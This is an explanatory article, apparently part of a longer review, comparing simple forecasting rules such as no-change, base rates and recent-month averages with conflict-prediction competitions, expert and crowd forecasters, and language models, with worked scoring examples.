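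| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| Weighted average of the entries | 0.559 | 0.385 |

On squared error, the combined entries had a skill score of 0.30 against the no-change forecast. On TADDA, the no-change forecast beat the combined entries and all nine country-level entries, though two entries for map squares beat it in some of the 2020/21 months. Hegre and colleagues later wrote that no change had beaten most of the models on common metrics, which fits the TADDA results but leaves out the no-change forecast's poor results on squared error.

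### How a score can reward predicting zero

TADDA stands for "targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation". It is the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual change, plus a penalty for getting the direction wrong. The penalty applies when the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of a tolerance band from −0.048 to 0.048, roughly a 5% change in deaths. The penalty equals the distance from the forecast to the edge of the band.

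Suppose that a country has a 60% chance of no change, a 30% chance of a change of +2 and a 10% chance of a change of −2. If the country had 10 deaths in the latest month, +2 means about 80. The average change is 0.4. The expected scores are:

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the average) | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0 (no change) | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The forecaster who reports the correct average beats the no-change forecast on squared error but does worse on TADDA, mostly because of TADDA's absolute-error term. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median is zero here because neither a rise nor a fall has a chance above 50%. In the 2017–2019 data, 72% of the changes were exactly zero, so a median of zero must have been common.

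The direction penalty pushes forecasts further towards zero. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, a forecaster is 62% sure that deaths will rise by more than the tolerance. Reporting the average gives a lower absolute error than reporting zero (0.195 against 0.216). With the penalty included, zero has the lower score (0.216 against 0.219). Forecasting a rise beyond the tolerance improves the expected score only if the probability of that rise is above (1 + the probability of a fall) / 2. If a fall has a 20% chance, the rise must have a chance of more than 60%.

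The competition's independent judges noticed the problem and based the accuracy awards on squared error alone. The organisers also introduced a second version of TADDA that treats zero as a separate direction, so that a forecast of no change incurs a penalty when deaths change. For their next competition, they asked for probabilities of different death tolls instead of a single expected change.

### Several recent months beat the latest one

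Repeating the latest month is a weak way to use a conflict's history. Bracher and colleagues tested a slightly better rule, which treats each of the last nine monthly death tolls as equally likely and forecasts the average of the changes they imply. Its mean squared error was 0.575, so this rule achieved 93% of the combined entries' improvement over no change. The squared errors at different horizons were:

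| Months ahead | No change | Last nine months | Combined entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.487 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 0.556 | 0.579 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.587 | 0.548 |
| 7 | 0.864 | 0.664 | 0.599 |

The nine-month rule was more accurate than the combined entries up to four months ahead and less accurate after that. The comparison slightly favours the entries, because the organisers weighted them by their errors in the same 2017–2019 period.

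These errors also show that death tolls don't follow a random walk. If they did, the squared error of the no-change forecast would be 3.5 times as large at seven months as at two, but it was only 28% larger. A single month's toll evidently contains a lot of temporary variation. Averaging several months smooths it out, as using a whole year's inflation did for Atkeson and Ohanian.

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) found that autoregressive models, which use only a conflict's own past, matched or beat more complex ones across several countries. Adding structural data about a country often helped little or made the forecasts worse.

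The choice of countries also affects how well such rules perform. *Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity* (2026) examines weekly ACLED counts for 15 Middle Eastern countries but leaves Kuwait out of its 2025 test because ACLED has no events there that year. This exclusion removes a case in which predicting zero would have been exactly right.

### Forecasting the full range of death tolls, 2023/24

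Thirteen teams entered 24 models in the second competition. They forecast the number of deaths from state-based conflict in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Nine teams covered the world's countries and six covered map squares in Africa and the Middle East, with two teams doing both. The teams also submitted forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the previous year.

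Most entries gave a large sample of possible death tolls for each place and month. Hegre and colleagues explain that a single number isn't enough because a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both give an average of 1.2, but only the first involves a risk of catastrophe.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to counts:

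CRPS = sum over x of (F(x) − o(x))²

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and o(x) is 1 if that happens and 0 if not. The CRPS is thus the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error, so the average score of a forecaster who always predicts zero is the average number of deaths.

Hegre and colleagues compare a forecast that gives 101 deaths a 10% chance with one that gives 120 deaths a 50% chance, where both give the remaining probability to zero deaths. Lower scores are better. If nobody dies, the first forecast scores 1.01 and the second 30. If 101 people die, they score 81.81 and 30. When the two outcomes are equally common, the second forecast is better, with an average of 30 against 41.41. But if 87% of months have no deaths, as in the real data, and 101 people die in each of the others, the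 first averages 11.5 and the second still 30. Predicting zero with certainty would average 13.1, only modestly worse than the first forecast.

The organisers also scored four naive baselines for countries over 2018 to 2023:

| Rule | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Repeat the latest month, with a little random variation | 158.16 |
| Zero deaths everywhere | 56.84 |
| Draw random months from any country over 20 years | 56.17 |
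| Draw from the same country's last 12 months | 49.36 |

The rule that repeats the latest month did worst because of 2023, when it scored 678.96 and predicting zero scored 53.54. Without that year, it would have averaged 54.0, slightly better than the 57.5 for predicting zero. The rule must have forecast far too many deaths in 2023. New wars, to which Hegre and colleagues attribute its poor later scores, can't explain a gap this large, because predicting zero misses them too. The rule's forecasts for 2023 started from October 2022, and the most likely cause of the error is Ethiopia, where a peace agreement in early November ended the war in Tigray after months of very heavy fighting.

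Drawing from the last 12 months limits this kind of error, because one extreme month gets only a twelfth of the probability. The organisers call this rule Conflictology. They added it after the competition had begun, though one team, Drauz and Becker, had entered at the start with a model based on the same idea.

In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology led the live rankings for both countries and map squares, ahead of every entry. The entries included neural networks, and *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes another entry, a model that used topics from more than six million newspaper articles. Two statistical models followed closely in the country ranking. The rankings covered only part of the forecast year, and a few large wars can decide them, so the order among close rivals may owe much to luck.

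Map squares are even harder for any method that predicts violence. In the training data for *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), whose models were the closest challengers on map squares, fewer than 0.4% of squares had any deaths in an average month. For 2018 to 2023, predicting zero everywhere and a version of Conflictology that draws on each square and its neighbours both scored 0.45. The Conflictology version did better on a second score, which measures the probability given to the range containing the actual death toll.

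### New wars and sudden escalation

If a country has had no deaths for a year, Conflictology gives peace a probability of 100%, so it misses every onset just as the no-change rule does. Its advantage over predicting zero comes entirely from countries with recent fighting, and it varies greatly from year to year:

| Year | Zero everywhere | Conflictology | Skill of Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
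| 2018 | 24.13 | 14.48 | 0.40 |
| 2019 | 23.02 | 9.15 | 0.60 |
| 2020 | 32.04 | 21.34 | 0.33 |
| 2021 | 87.34 | 76.85 | 0.12 |
| 2022 | 120.97 | 124.00 | −0.03 |
| 2023 | 53.54 | 50.36 | 0.06 |

The skill nearly disappeared when large wars began or escalated. The forecasts for 2021 used data up to October 2020, the month before war broke out in Tigray. Those for 2022 used data from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine had seen fighting since 2014, so the invasion escalated an existing conflict, but recent death tolls did not indicate how large the escalation would be.

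People who use early warnings care most about large-scale violence in places that have had little of it. Hegre and colleagues point out that a warning is most useful before such violence begins. The judges of the first competition said that forecasts based on past violence alone have limited value for policy, because diplomats and aid agencies cannot change what has already happened. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* reports that VIEWS projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. All five already had active conflicts, so the list gives no warning of a new conflict.

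There is little evidence that any method predicts the onset of conflict well. Hegre and colleagues say that even sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. Most of the country-level entries missed the spread of Islamic State violence from Mozambique into Tanzania in October 2020.

Vesco argues more hopefully in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that complex models are probably picking up a real signal. In the 2020/21 competition, almost all the entries did better than the organisers' benchmark model on cases in which deaths rose or fell. But this result combines onsets with changes in existing wars, and scoring only the cases that turned out to be surprises also creates a statistical problem.

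One of the two models close behind Conflictology does allow for onsets. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) assigns each country to a conflict state and estimates its chance of moving to another, so a peaceful country can have some probability of war. The model may still be poor at identifying which peaceful countries are at risk.

An overall CRPS is also a poor test of that ability. Suppose 100 peaceful countries face an average 2% chance of a war that would kill 1,000 people in a month. Predicting zero deaths everywhere has an expected score of 20, and giving every country a 2% chance scores 19.6. A better-informed forecaster correctly gives ten of the countries an 11% chance and the other 90 a 1% chance, which scores 18.7. An aid agency would learn where to expect more than half of the new wars, but the forecaster's score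 is only 6.5% better than the score for predicting zero. A single bad forecast for an ongoing war could cancel the gain.

### Language models on conflict data

A no-change forecast is hard to beat on accuracy in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), a study of language models that forecast escalation. In its main test, the models forecast whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130% of a two-week baseline. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 21% of the 310 cases, which come from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Always predicting no escalation is therefore right 79% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.21, but it misses all of the roughly 65 escalations. Assigning every case a 21% probability would score 0.17.

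The language model in this test also receives ACLED statistics and forecasts from two machine-learning models, so if it beat the no-change rule, those inputs could account for the whole improvement.

Some of the escalations may be noise. If deaths occur independently at a steady average of ten per fortnight, one fortnight's toll will exceed the previous one by more than 30% about 28% of the time. A rise from three deaths to four passes the 30% threshold, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,250 doesn't.

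*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* compares language models with fixed rules, using Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o on 660 cases in 22 countries. For conflicts with little media coverage, Llama predicted escalation every time, so its score matched an always-Yes rule. For heavily covered conflicts, GPT-4o predicted no escalation every time and missed all five escalations, as a no-change forecast would have. *Invisible Conflicts*, another version of the study, concludes that the models put conflicts into categories instead of forecasting them. The results for these two groups fit that conclusion, but both models date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

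*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) prompted language models to classify the coming period as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and to estimate the number of deaths. Retrieving outside information improved the overall results, especially for monthly forecasts. But a model given recent figures can simply repeat them, so the improvement could come from persistence alone rather than insight into the conflict.

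*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) questioned several models at successive stages of the 2026 Middle East war. None predicted a world war, even as the fighting spread and casualties rose. The models cited deterrence and the limits of the conflict, but a rule that always predicts no world war would have given the same answers.

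## Simple rules against experts and crowds on political questions

Human experts have also had trouble beating simple rules. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported almost 20 years of forecasts by 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical participant had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. The questions included whether a coup would oust Mikhail Gorbachev and whether Canada would break up, according to *The Limits of Expertise* on The Scholar's Stage.

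In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) count about 28,000 predictions. Another common figure, 82,361, appears to come from counting the three probabilities in each prediction separately.

A typical question had three possible outcomes, one of which was the status quo, and participants divided ten points among the three. For example, a government might keep its position at the next election, strengthen it or lose it. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

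### Experts and their mechanical rivals

Tetlock compared the participants with four kinds of mechanical forecast:

- Equal odds gives each of the three outcomes one chance in three. Tetlock likened it to a chimpanzee throwing darts.
- A base-rate rule gives each outcome its past frequency, either over a long period or over the last few years.
- An extrapolation rule favours the outcome that would continue a country's own recent course. A cautious version tilts the odds towards that outcome, while an aggressive version puts most of the probability on it.
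- A generalised autoregressive distributed lag model predicts a variable from its own past values and those of related variables. An analyst has to choose the related variables, so this is more than a naive baseline.

Base-rate and extrapolation rules can disagree. If governments in a region usually hold their position but one ruling party has lost ground in two consecutive elections, a base-rate rule predicts no change, while an extrapolation rule predicts further losses.

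*Overcoming Our Aversion* reports that the average expert did slightly better than equal odds and slightly worse than extrapolation. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report that experts had trouble beating base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

| Mechanical forecast | Result for the experts |
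|---|---|
| Equal odds | Average expert slightly better |
| Base rates | Experts had trouble doing better |
| Extrapolation | Average expert slightly worse |
| Autoregressive models | Even the best experts much worse |

These averages combine two groups. Tetlock's "hedgehogs" explained most things with one big idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible, and they did worse than assigning equal odds to every outcome. His "foxes" drew on many ideas and hedged more. They beat equal odds but "only barely beat" rules such as always predicting no change, according to a passage from Tetlock's later book quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*.

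The statistical models were much more accurate than the human forecasters. *Book review expert political judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock's figures, in which the best humans could hardly predict more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while the models explained 47% on average. Explained variability is the discrimination term of the Brier score decomposition divided by outcome uncertainty, so it does not measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who explained 20% would have a skill score of 0.20 against the best constant forecast, and any miscalibration would lower that score. Such models need a long numerical series, so they are better suited to forecasting inflation or public debt than coups.

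Assigning equal odds to every outcome does not separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones, so experts who could do so should have beaten it easily. Poor calibration removed much of their advantage. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that specialists did so more than professionals forecasting outside their field.

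To see how costly this can be, suppose that the status quo holds half the time and that changes in either direction are equally common. The table uses Brier's original doubled scale, which also works for questions with more than two answers:

| Forecast on every question (status quo, more, less) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Base rates: 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.625 |
| Equal odds | 0.667 |
| Too much change: 30%, 35%, 35% | 0.685 |

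An expert with this bias needs some real discrimination just to draw level with the chimpanzee.

The bias also appears in more recent forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports that specialists in American politics, the least pessimistic group of political scientists, overstated the probability of such events by almost 20 percentage points. A bias of that size by itself adds nearly 0.04 to the usual Brier score.

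### What "no better than chance" meant

On some kinds of question, experts know less than they think or struggle to beat very simple benchmarks, as Tetlock describes the finding in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. There, and elsewhere with colleagues, he rejects the conclusion many readers drew, that experts forecast no better than chance.

The equal-odds rule is also better informed than it looks, because someone who knew the subject chose the three outcomes. If growth is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the three ranges in the growth question have probabilities of 31%, 38% and 31%, which are close to one third each.

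The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, which stand for assigning equal odds to every outcome. Tetlock deliberately avoided what he called "dumb questions". If he had asked whether growth would exceed a million per cent, every expert would have beaten equal odds. Caplan's point weakens the comparison with chimps, but not the comparison with extrapolation. Collins points out that extrapolation is the more suitable baseline, and that the experts did poorly against it.

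Berkeley undergraduates, who also took part, did far worse than the experts. Expertise therefore seems to have helped, but its benefit levelled off quickly, since specialists did about as well as professionals from other fields. Collins also suggests that many experts answered without much thought because little was at stake. More effort might have helped them, but low effort doesn't explain why they did no better in their own fields, where they should have known the most.

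Tetlock's rankings are for individuals, but averaged forecasts did better than most individuals' forecasts. The average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. The hedgehogs' boldest errors went in different directions and largely cancelled out. A crowd might therefore beat a simple rule that its typical member can't beat.

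### The Good Judgment Project's crowd baseline

The US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015 tested crowds by having five teams answer hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers picked questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This removed many of the near-certain cases on which a no-change rule scores best.

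The official benchmark was the average forecast of a control group. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, beat this average by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These margins are large, but they don't show how either group compared with a forecast of no change. If the control group overestimated change as Tetlock's experts had, that forecast might have beaten it too.

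The book also reports that the first superforecasters scored 0.25 on the doubled scale in the first year, while the other forecasters scored 0.37. The project selected the superforecasters for those scores, so luck must have contributed. But the gap widened in later years, whereas a gap due only to luck should have narrowed. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 80 days ahead.

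Choosing good forecasters seems to have mattered more than how the project combined their forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues) found that small elite crowds beat larger ones, while prediction markets and polls of forecasters were statistically tied.

Merkle and Hartman compare four of the tournament's forecasting systems with a base rate that a forecaster would not use. Over 76 questions, the systems scored between 0.320 and 0.353, against 0.769 for a "base rate judge", which would give the best system a skill score of 0.58. But to apply one formula to every question, they added impossible answers until each question had five, and then shuffled the answers. On a yes/no question, this base rate is therefore roughly 20% for each real answer and 60% in total for the three impossible ones.

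Assigning equal odds to the real answers is a fairer comparison. About 70% of the questions had two answers, and equal odds scores 0.50 on those. The rest had three to five answers, mostly ordered ranges, where the tournament's rules penalise near misses less. Equal odds would have scored about 0.5 overall, and measured against that, the best system's skill falls to about 0.36. This figure still includes the benefit of late news, because the scores average each day's forecast until the question closed.

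A status-quo rule could have done much better than equal odds. If every question had two possible answers and 20% ended in a change, giving change a 20% chance every time would score 0.32, the same as the best system. If only 16% ended in a change, forecasting no change with certainty would also score 0.32. Merkle and Hartman mention that analysts can relabel answers as "status quo maintained" or "status quo overturned", which would allow this comparison, but their example doesn't use these labels. Their scores therefore don't show how much of the systems' accuracy came from expecting things to stay the same.

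### Volunteers against automatic forecasts

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, directly compared people with a mechanical rule. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) analyses its first trial, from 2018. The forecasters were unpaid volunteers and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Beger and Ward's program, which did not use news, fitted an ARIMA model to the past values of a series and turned its forecast into probabilities.

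The program could forecast only 49 of the 156 questions, such as South Africa's long-term interest rate and the number of people Boko Haram would kill in June. Beger and Ward's headline scores of 0.39 for the program, 0.32 for volunteers and 0.43 for the paid workers therefore cover different questions. The last two columns below come from their more detailed figures and cover only the program's 49 questions:

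| Forecaster | All forecasts | 49 questions, each forecast counting equally | 49 questions, each question counting roughly equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Program | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Paid workers | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The volunteers' skill against the program is 0.29 if each forecast counts equally, but only about 0.09 if each question does. Volunteers chose what to forecast and how often, and they forecast more often on questions where they scored well. The paid workers did about as well as the program on the questions that both forecast, although their headline score is worse.

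All these figures are averages of individual scores. An average of several people's probabilities never has a worse Brier score than the average of their individual scores, so a crowd forecast from the same volunteers would probably have had a larger lead.

### Where the automatic forecasts won

The program's results varied widely by subject. The table gives some of the largest groups and the clearest differences (lower is better):

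| Subject or data source | Questions | Program | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED conflict counts, several ranges | 4 | 0.371 | 0.790 | 0.554 |
| Boko Haram killings | 2 | 0.355 | 0.648 | 0.504 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.231 | 0.517 | 0.321 |
| Share prices | 4 | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| Oil production (OPEC) | 5 | 0.283 | 0.209 | 0.222 |
| Economic data from the OECD | 7 | 0.430 | 0.356 | 0.534 |
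| ACLED conflict counts, yes/no | 7 | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.533 |
| US economic data from FRED | 2 | 0.580 | 0.290 | 0.488 |
| Food price index | 3 | 0.386 | 0.121 | 0.220 |

The program's biggest wins were on counts of violent events and hacking incidents. People needed some technical skill to add up the individual records and see the recent trend in these counts. The program may therefore have won because it had the right numbers rather than because it extrapolated them well.

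On the conflict-count questions with several ranges, the volunteers would have scored better by giving every range the same probability. Under the tournament's scoring of ordered ranges, equal probabilities can't score worse than 0.60. The volunteers scored 0.790 on the ACLED questions and 0.648 on the Boko Haram questions. There were only six such questions, but the result fits the finding from the conflict competitions that recent death tolls are hard to improve on as forecasts.

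People did best where they could find information that the program lacked. While a question is open, a program that uses a monthly series may get only one or two new values, but a person can follow news and prices within the month. This could explain the volunteers' large lead on food prices. Professional economists have a similar advantage when forecasting the current quarter.

Some of the program's defeats had technical causes. The program couldn't easily read the PDF reports containing Iraq's official oil figures, so it used another source, which put Iraq's output in the wrong answer range. On yes/no conflict questions, the program scored 0.611, worse than the 0.50 from always forecasting 50%, possibly because of how it converted counts into probabilities. A simple rule with correct data might have narrowed the volunteers' lead.

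### Combining people and programs

The first trial gave little sign that people benefited from seeing the program's forecasts. On questions with a program forecast, volunteers who saw both the forecast and a chart of past values scored 0.32, where lower is better. Those who saw only the chart scored 0.23, and those who saw neither scored 0.28. The chart probably doesn't explain all of the chart-only group's advantage, since that group also did best on questions that had no chart.

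Volunteers who could see the program's forecasts must have made little use of them. On the ten questions where the program did best, its error was 55% below the average for all groups, while theirs was 24% above it. If they had been copying the program's forecasts, including the bad ones, they should have done well on these questions.

A later, larger trial had a better result. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) tested a system called SAGE with 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months. Users chose how much weight to give the program's forecasts, and SAGE then combined human and program forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. The hybrid system was more accurate than a human-only version. Skilled forecasters who saw program forecasts also did better than those who saw only past data.

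The two trials don't necessarily conflict. SAGE added the program's forecast to the final average, which could correct for users who ignored it when it was good. SAGE's success suggests that simple extrapolation contains information that people don't fully use, even when their own forecasts are more accurate.

### Starting from a base rate and adjusting

A forecaster can also combine the two approaches without a computer by starting from a base rate and adjusting it for what is different about the case. Suppose a question asks whether a ceasefire will collapse within six months, and 40% of comparable ceasefires collapsed within a year.

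The forecaster first converts the rate to a six-month period. If the risk is constant, the chance of collapse within that time is 1 − √0.6, or about 23%. Ceasefires may be most fragile at the start, in which case the figure should be higher for a new one.

The forecaster then adjusts for the news. Suppose one side has moved artillery towards the front, and such movements are three times as common before a collapse as at other times. By Bayes' rule, the odds of collapse triple from 0.29 to 0.87, a probability of 47%. A forecaster who began with the artillery might have said 80%, without asking how often ceasefires survive such moves.

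People often make mistakes when converting an annual risk into a risk over a longer period. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% annual risk of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the risk of at least one war over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some people add up the annual risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%.

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recommends Bayesian methods for events without a clear reference class, such as war with North Korea. The resulting forecast can still be useful, but its starting probability is the forecaster's own judgment rather than a naive baseline.

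Starting with the details can make forecasters overestimate a scenario's probability, because a scenario seems more likely once someone has imagined it. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts about specific ways Canada might break up or stay together. Their probabilities should have summed to 1, but the average sum was 1.58, and 2.09 for the foxes. The effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which the status quo survived. Forecasters can check the total probability they give such scenarios against a base rate.

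The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in these methods or not. The training took less than an hour, covered reference classes and several other techniques, and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Because assignment was random, the training probably caused the improvement, but it is impossible to say how much came from base rates because the techniques were taught together. The effect was also modest. A 10% improvement on the ordinary forecasters' Brier score of 0.37 would close less than a third of the gap to the first superforecasters.

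*Predicting elections* (2018) better isolates the value of a base rate, though it involved no training. In the four US presidential elections from 2004 to 2016, the typical expert's forecast of the popular vote had a 7% larger error than a polling average from the same day. Combining the experts' forecasts with one based on "fundamentals", such as the state of the economy, reduced their error by 24%. The experts had followed the polls closely and given too little weight to what usually happens under similar conditions.

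AI systems may be able to look up base rates more thoroughly than people. In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), de Neufville argues that people often rely on judgment when analysis would take too long, but an AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical frequencies.

### When crowds beat simple rules

Crowds have done best against simple rules on questions that resolve within a year, when news arrives that the rules ignore. The best of Merkle and Hartman's four systems had roughly 36% less error than equal odds. Early in a question's life, the Metaculus community had 35% less error than the category base rate, a rather weak baseline. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where the program had to forecast a particular series, individual volunteers had between 9% and 29% less error than the program, but they did much worse than it on counts of violent events.

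The advantage shrinks at longer horizons. Tetlock told Edge that hardly anyone does much better than assigning equal odds to every outcome on questions about five years ahead, and that those who do still don't beat simple extrapolation.

Some long-range questions are easier because the subject changes slowly. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead, about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small, and forecasters had little time to think.

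The study's selection rule also favours a status-quo forecast. Tetlock and colleagues included only subjects with a rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years, so predicting no change would be right at least 75% of the time. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons, so their knowledge was useful, but we can't tell from this whether they beat a constant forecast at the base rate.

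## Simple rules on ForecastBench's dataset questions

ForecastBench generates its dataset questions by filling in templates from public databases, so a fixed rule can answer every one of them, although the best rule differs by template. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, by contrast, the automatic program could forecast only 49 of 156 questions.

### From database to question

According to Karger and colleagues, the question bank in July 2024 held 3,220 questions from ACLED, 509 from Yahoo! Finance, 428 from Wikipedia, 166 from FRED and 52 from DBnomics, a site that gathers statistics from many institutions. Each question set draws equally on the five sources, so the 52 DBnomics questions, on subjects such as the temperature at French weather stations, count as much as the 3,220 ACLED questions on political violence and protest. Two of the sources concern the economy and one concerns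 conflict. None of the dataset questions were in the benchmark's politics and governance category.

Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years after the forecast is due. In the 21 July 2024 round, these dates range from 28 July 2024 to 19 July 2034.

Forecasters also see the freeze value, which is about ten days old when forecasts are due. For the Abbeville weather station, the freeze value was 17.95°C on 12 July. But the question asked whether a later day would be warmer than 21 July, so forecasters could improve their forecasts by looking up a newer temperature.

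### Five templates and their naive answers

The table gives one question from each source and the answer from a simple rule. The percentages rest on the illustrative assumptions explained below.

| Source | Question | Naive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Finance | Will a company's share price be higher than it is now? | 51% after a week, 56% after six months |
| FRED | Will 30-year expected inflation have increased in a year? | About 50% |
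| ACLED | Will the Philippines have more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the past year? | 10% to 44%, lower if riots come in bursts |
| DBnomics | Will Abbeville be warmer than it was on 21 July? | 50% in August, 2% in October, near 0% in January |
| Wikipedia | Will Summer McIntosh still hold the 400m medley world record in 30 days? | 98% |

The share-price question follows the form in Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. If a share gains 0.6% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 9%, the threshold formula for a random walk with drift gives the probabilities in the table. Forecasting these probabilities scores between 0.246 and 0.250, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Only a forecaster who can tell which shares will rise could do much better.

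The FRED question also has a naive answer near 50% if the series is equally likely to rise or fall, but over short periods the answer depends on how often new values appear. If a series gets one new value a month and the old value stands until then, a seven-day window contains a new value about 23% of the time. If half the changes are increases, the chance of an increase that week is about 12%. Always forecasting 12% on such questions would score about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

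On the riots question, the naive answer is below 50% because counts are lopsided. A country can't have fewer than zero riots, but it can occasionally have very many, which pulls the average above the typical month. This happens even if riots occur independently at a steady rate:

| Average riots per 30 days | Chance of exceeding the average |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 20 | 44% |

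Bursts of violence lower the probability further. If a country had two riots in each of ten months and 14 in each of the other two, its monthly average was four, but only two of the twelve months (17%) exceeded it. The probability is higher if the latest month was one of the violent ones, since unrest tends to persist.

At the seven-day horizon, much of the data that decides the question may already be public. The question covers riots in the 30 days before the resolution date, and 23 of those days come before the forecast is due. If the average is four and ACLED already shows five riots in those 23 days, the answer will be Yes unless ACLED revises its data. If it shows only two, three more would have to occur in the last week for a Yes, which has about a 7% chance at the usual rate. A forecaster who looks up the current count can therefore do much better than one who uses the yearly frequency,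 even without any insight into Philippine politics.

A random walk fits the temperature question badly. It gives 50% at every horizon, although a day in January will almost certainly be colder than a day in July. Suppose Abbeville's daily average temperature is 18°C on 21 July, and that temperatures average 18°C in late July and August, 12°C in mid-October and 4°C in mid-January, with a standard deviation of three or four degrees. These figures give the probabilities in the table, which have an expected score of about 0.13 over the four horizons up to 180 days, roughly half that of always forecasting 50%. If 21 July were unusually warm, averaging 22°C, the chance that the day a week later would be warmer still would be only 9%.

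Like the inflation and riots questions, the question about the Canadian swimmer McIntosh comes from ForecastBench's round of 28 September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the record is broken once every five years on average, it has a 98% chance of lasting 30 days but only a 14% chance of lasting ten years. The chance that McIntosh still holds the record is slightly higher in both cases, because she could be the one who breaks it.

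Another Wikipedia template is for questions about whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%. In July 2024, Sarasadat Khademalsharieh was rated 2489, so she needed 25 more points. If monthly changes in her rating have a standard deviation of eight points, her chance of gaining enough is about 0.1% after one month and 10% after six.

### The human round of July 2024

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public to answer questions from a 200-question set. Each member of the public spent about an hour on 20 questions, and an average of 49 people answered each question. The superforecasters had nine days, and worked alone on 20 questions before they could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question.

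The table gives the scores on dataset questions for horizons up to 180 days. The human scores are for each group's median forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.45 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.39 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 |

These skill scores look high partly because always forecasting 50% is a weak baseline. That forecast is nearly right for questions about share prices but very wrong for questions about world records, so part of each forecaster's skill score comes from knowing that records usually stand and that January is cold.

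News articles didn't help the models on these questions. Claude scored 0.138 without them and 0.142 with them, and GPT-4o scored 0.161 and 0.162. One would expect this if the answers depend mostly on a series' past behaviour, although the retrieval system may also have found the wrong articles.

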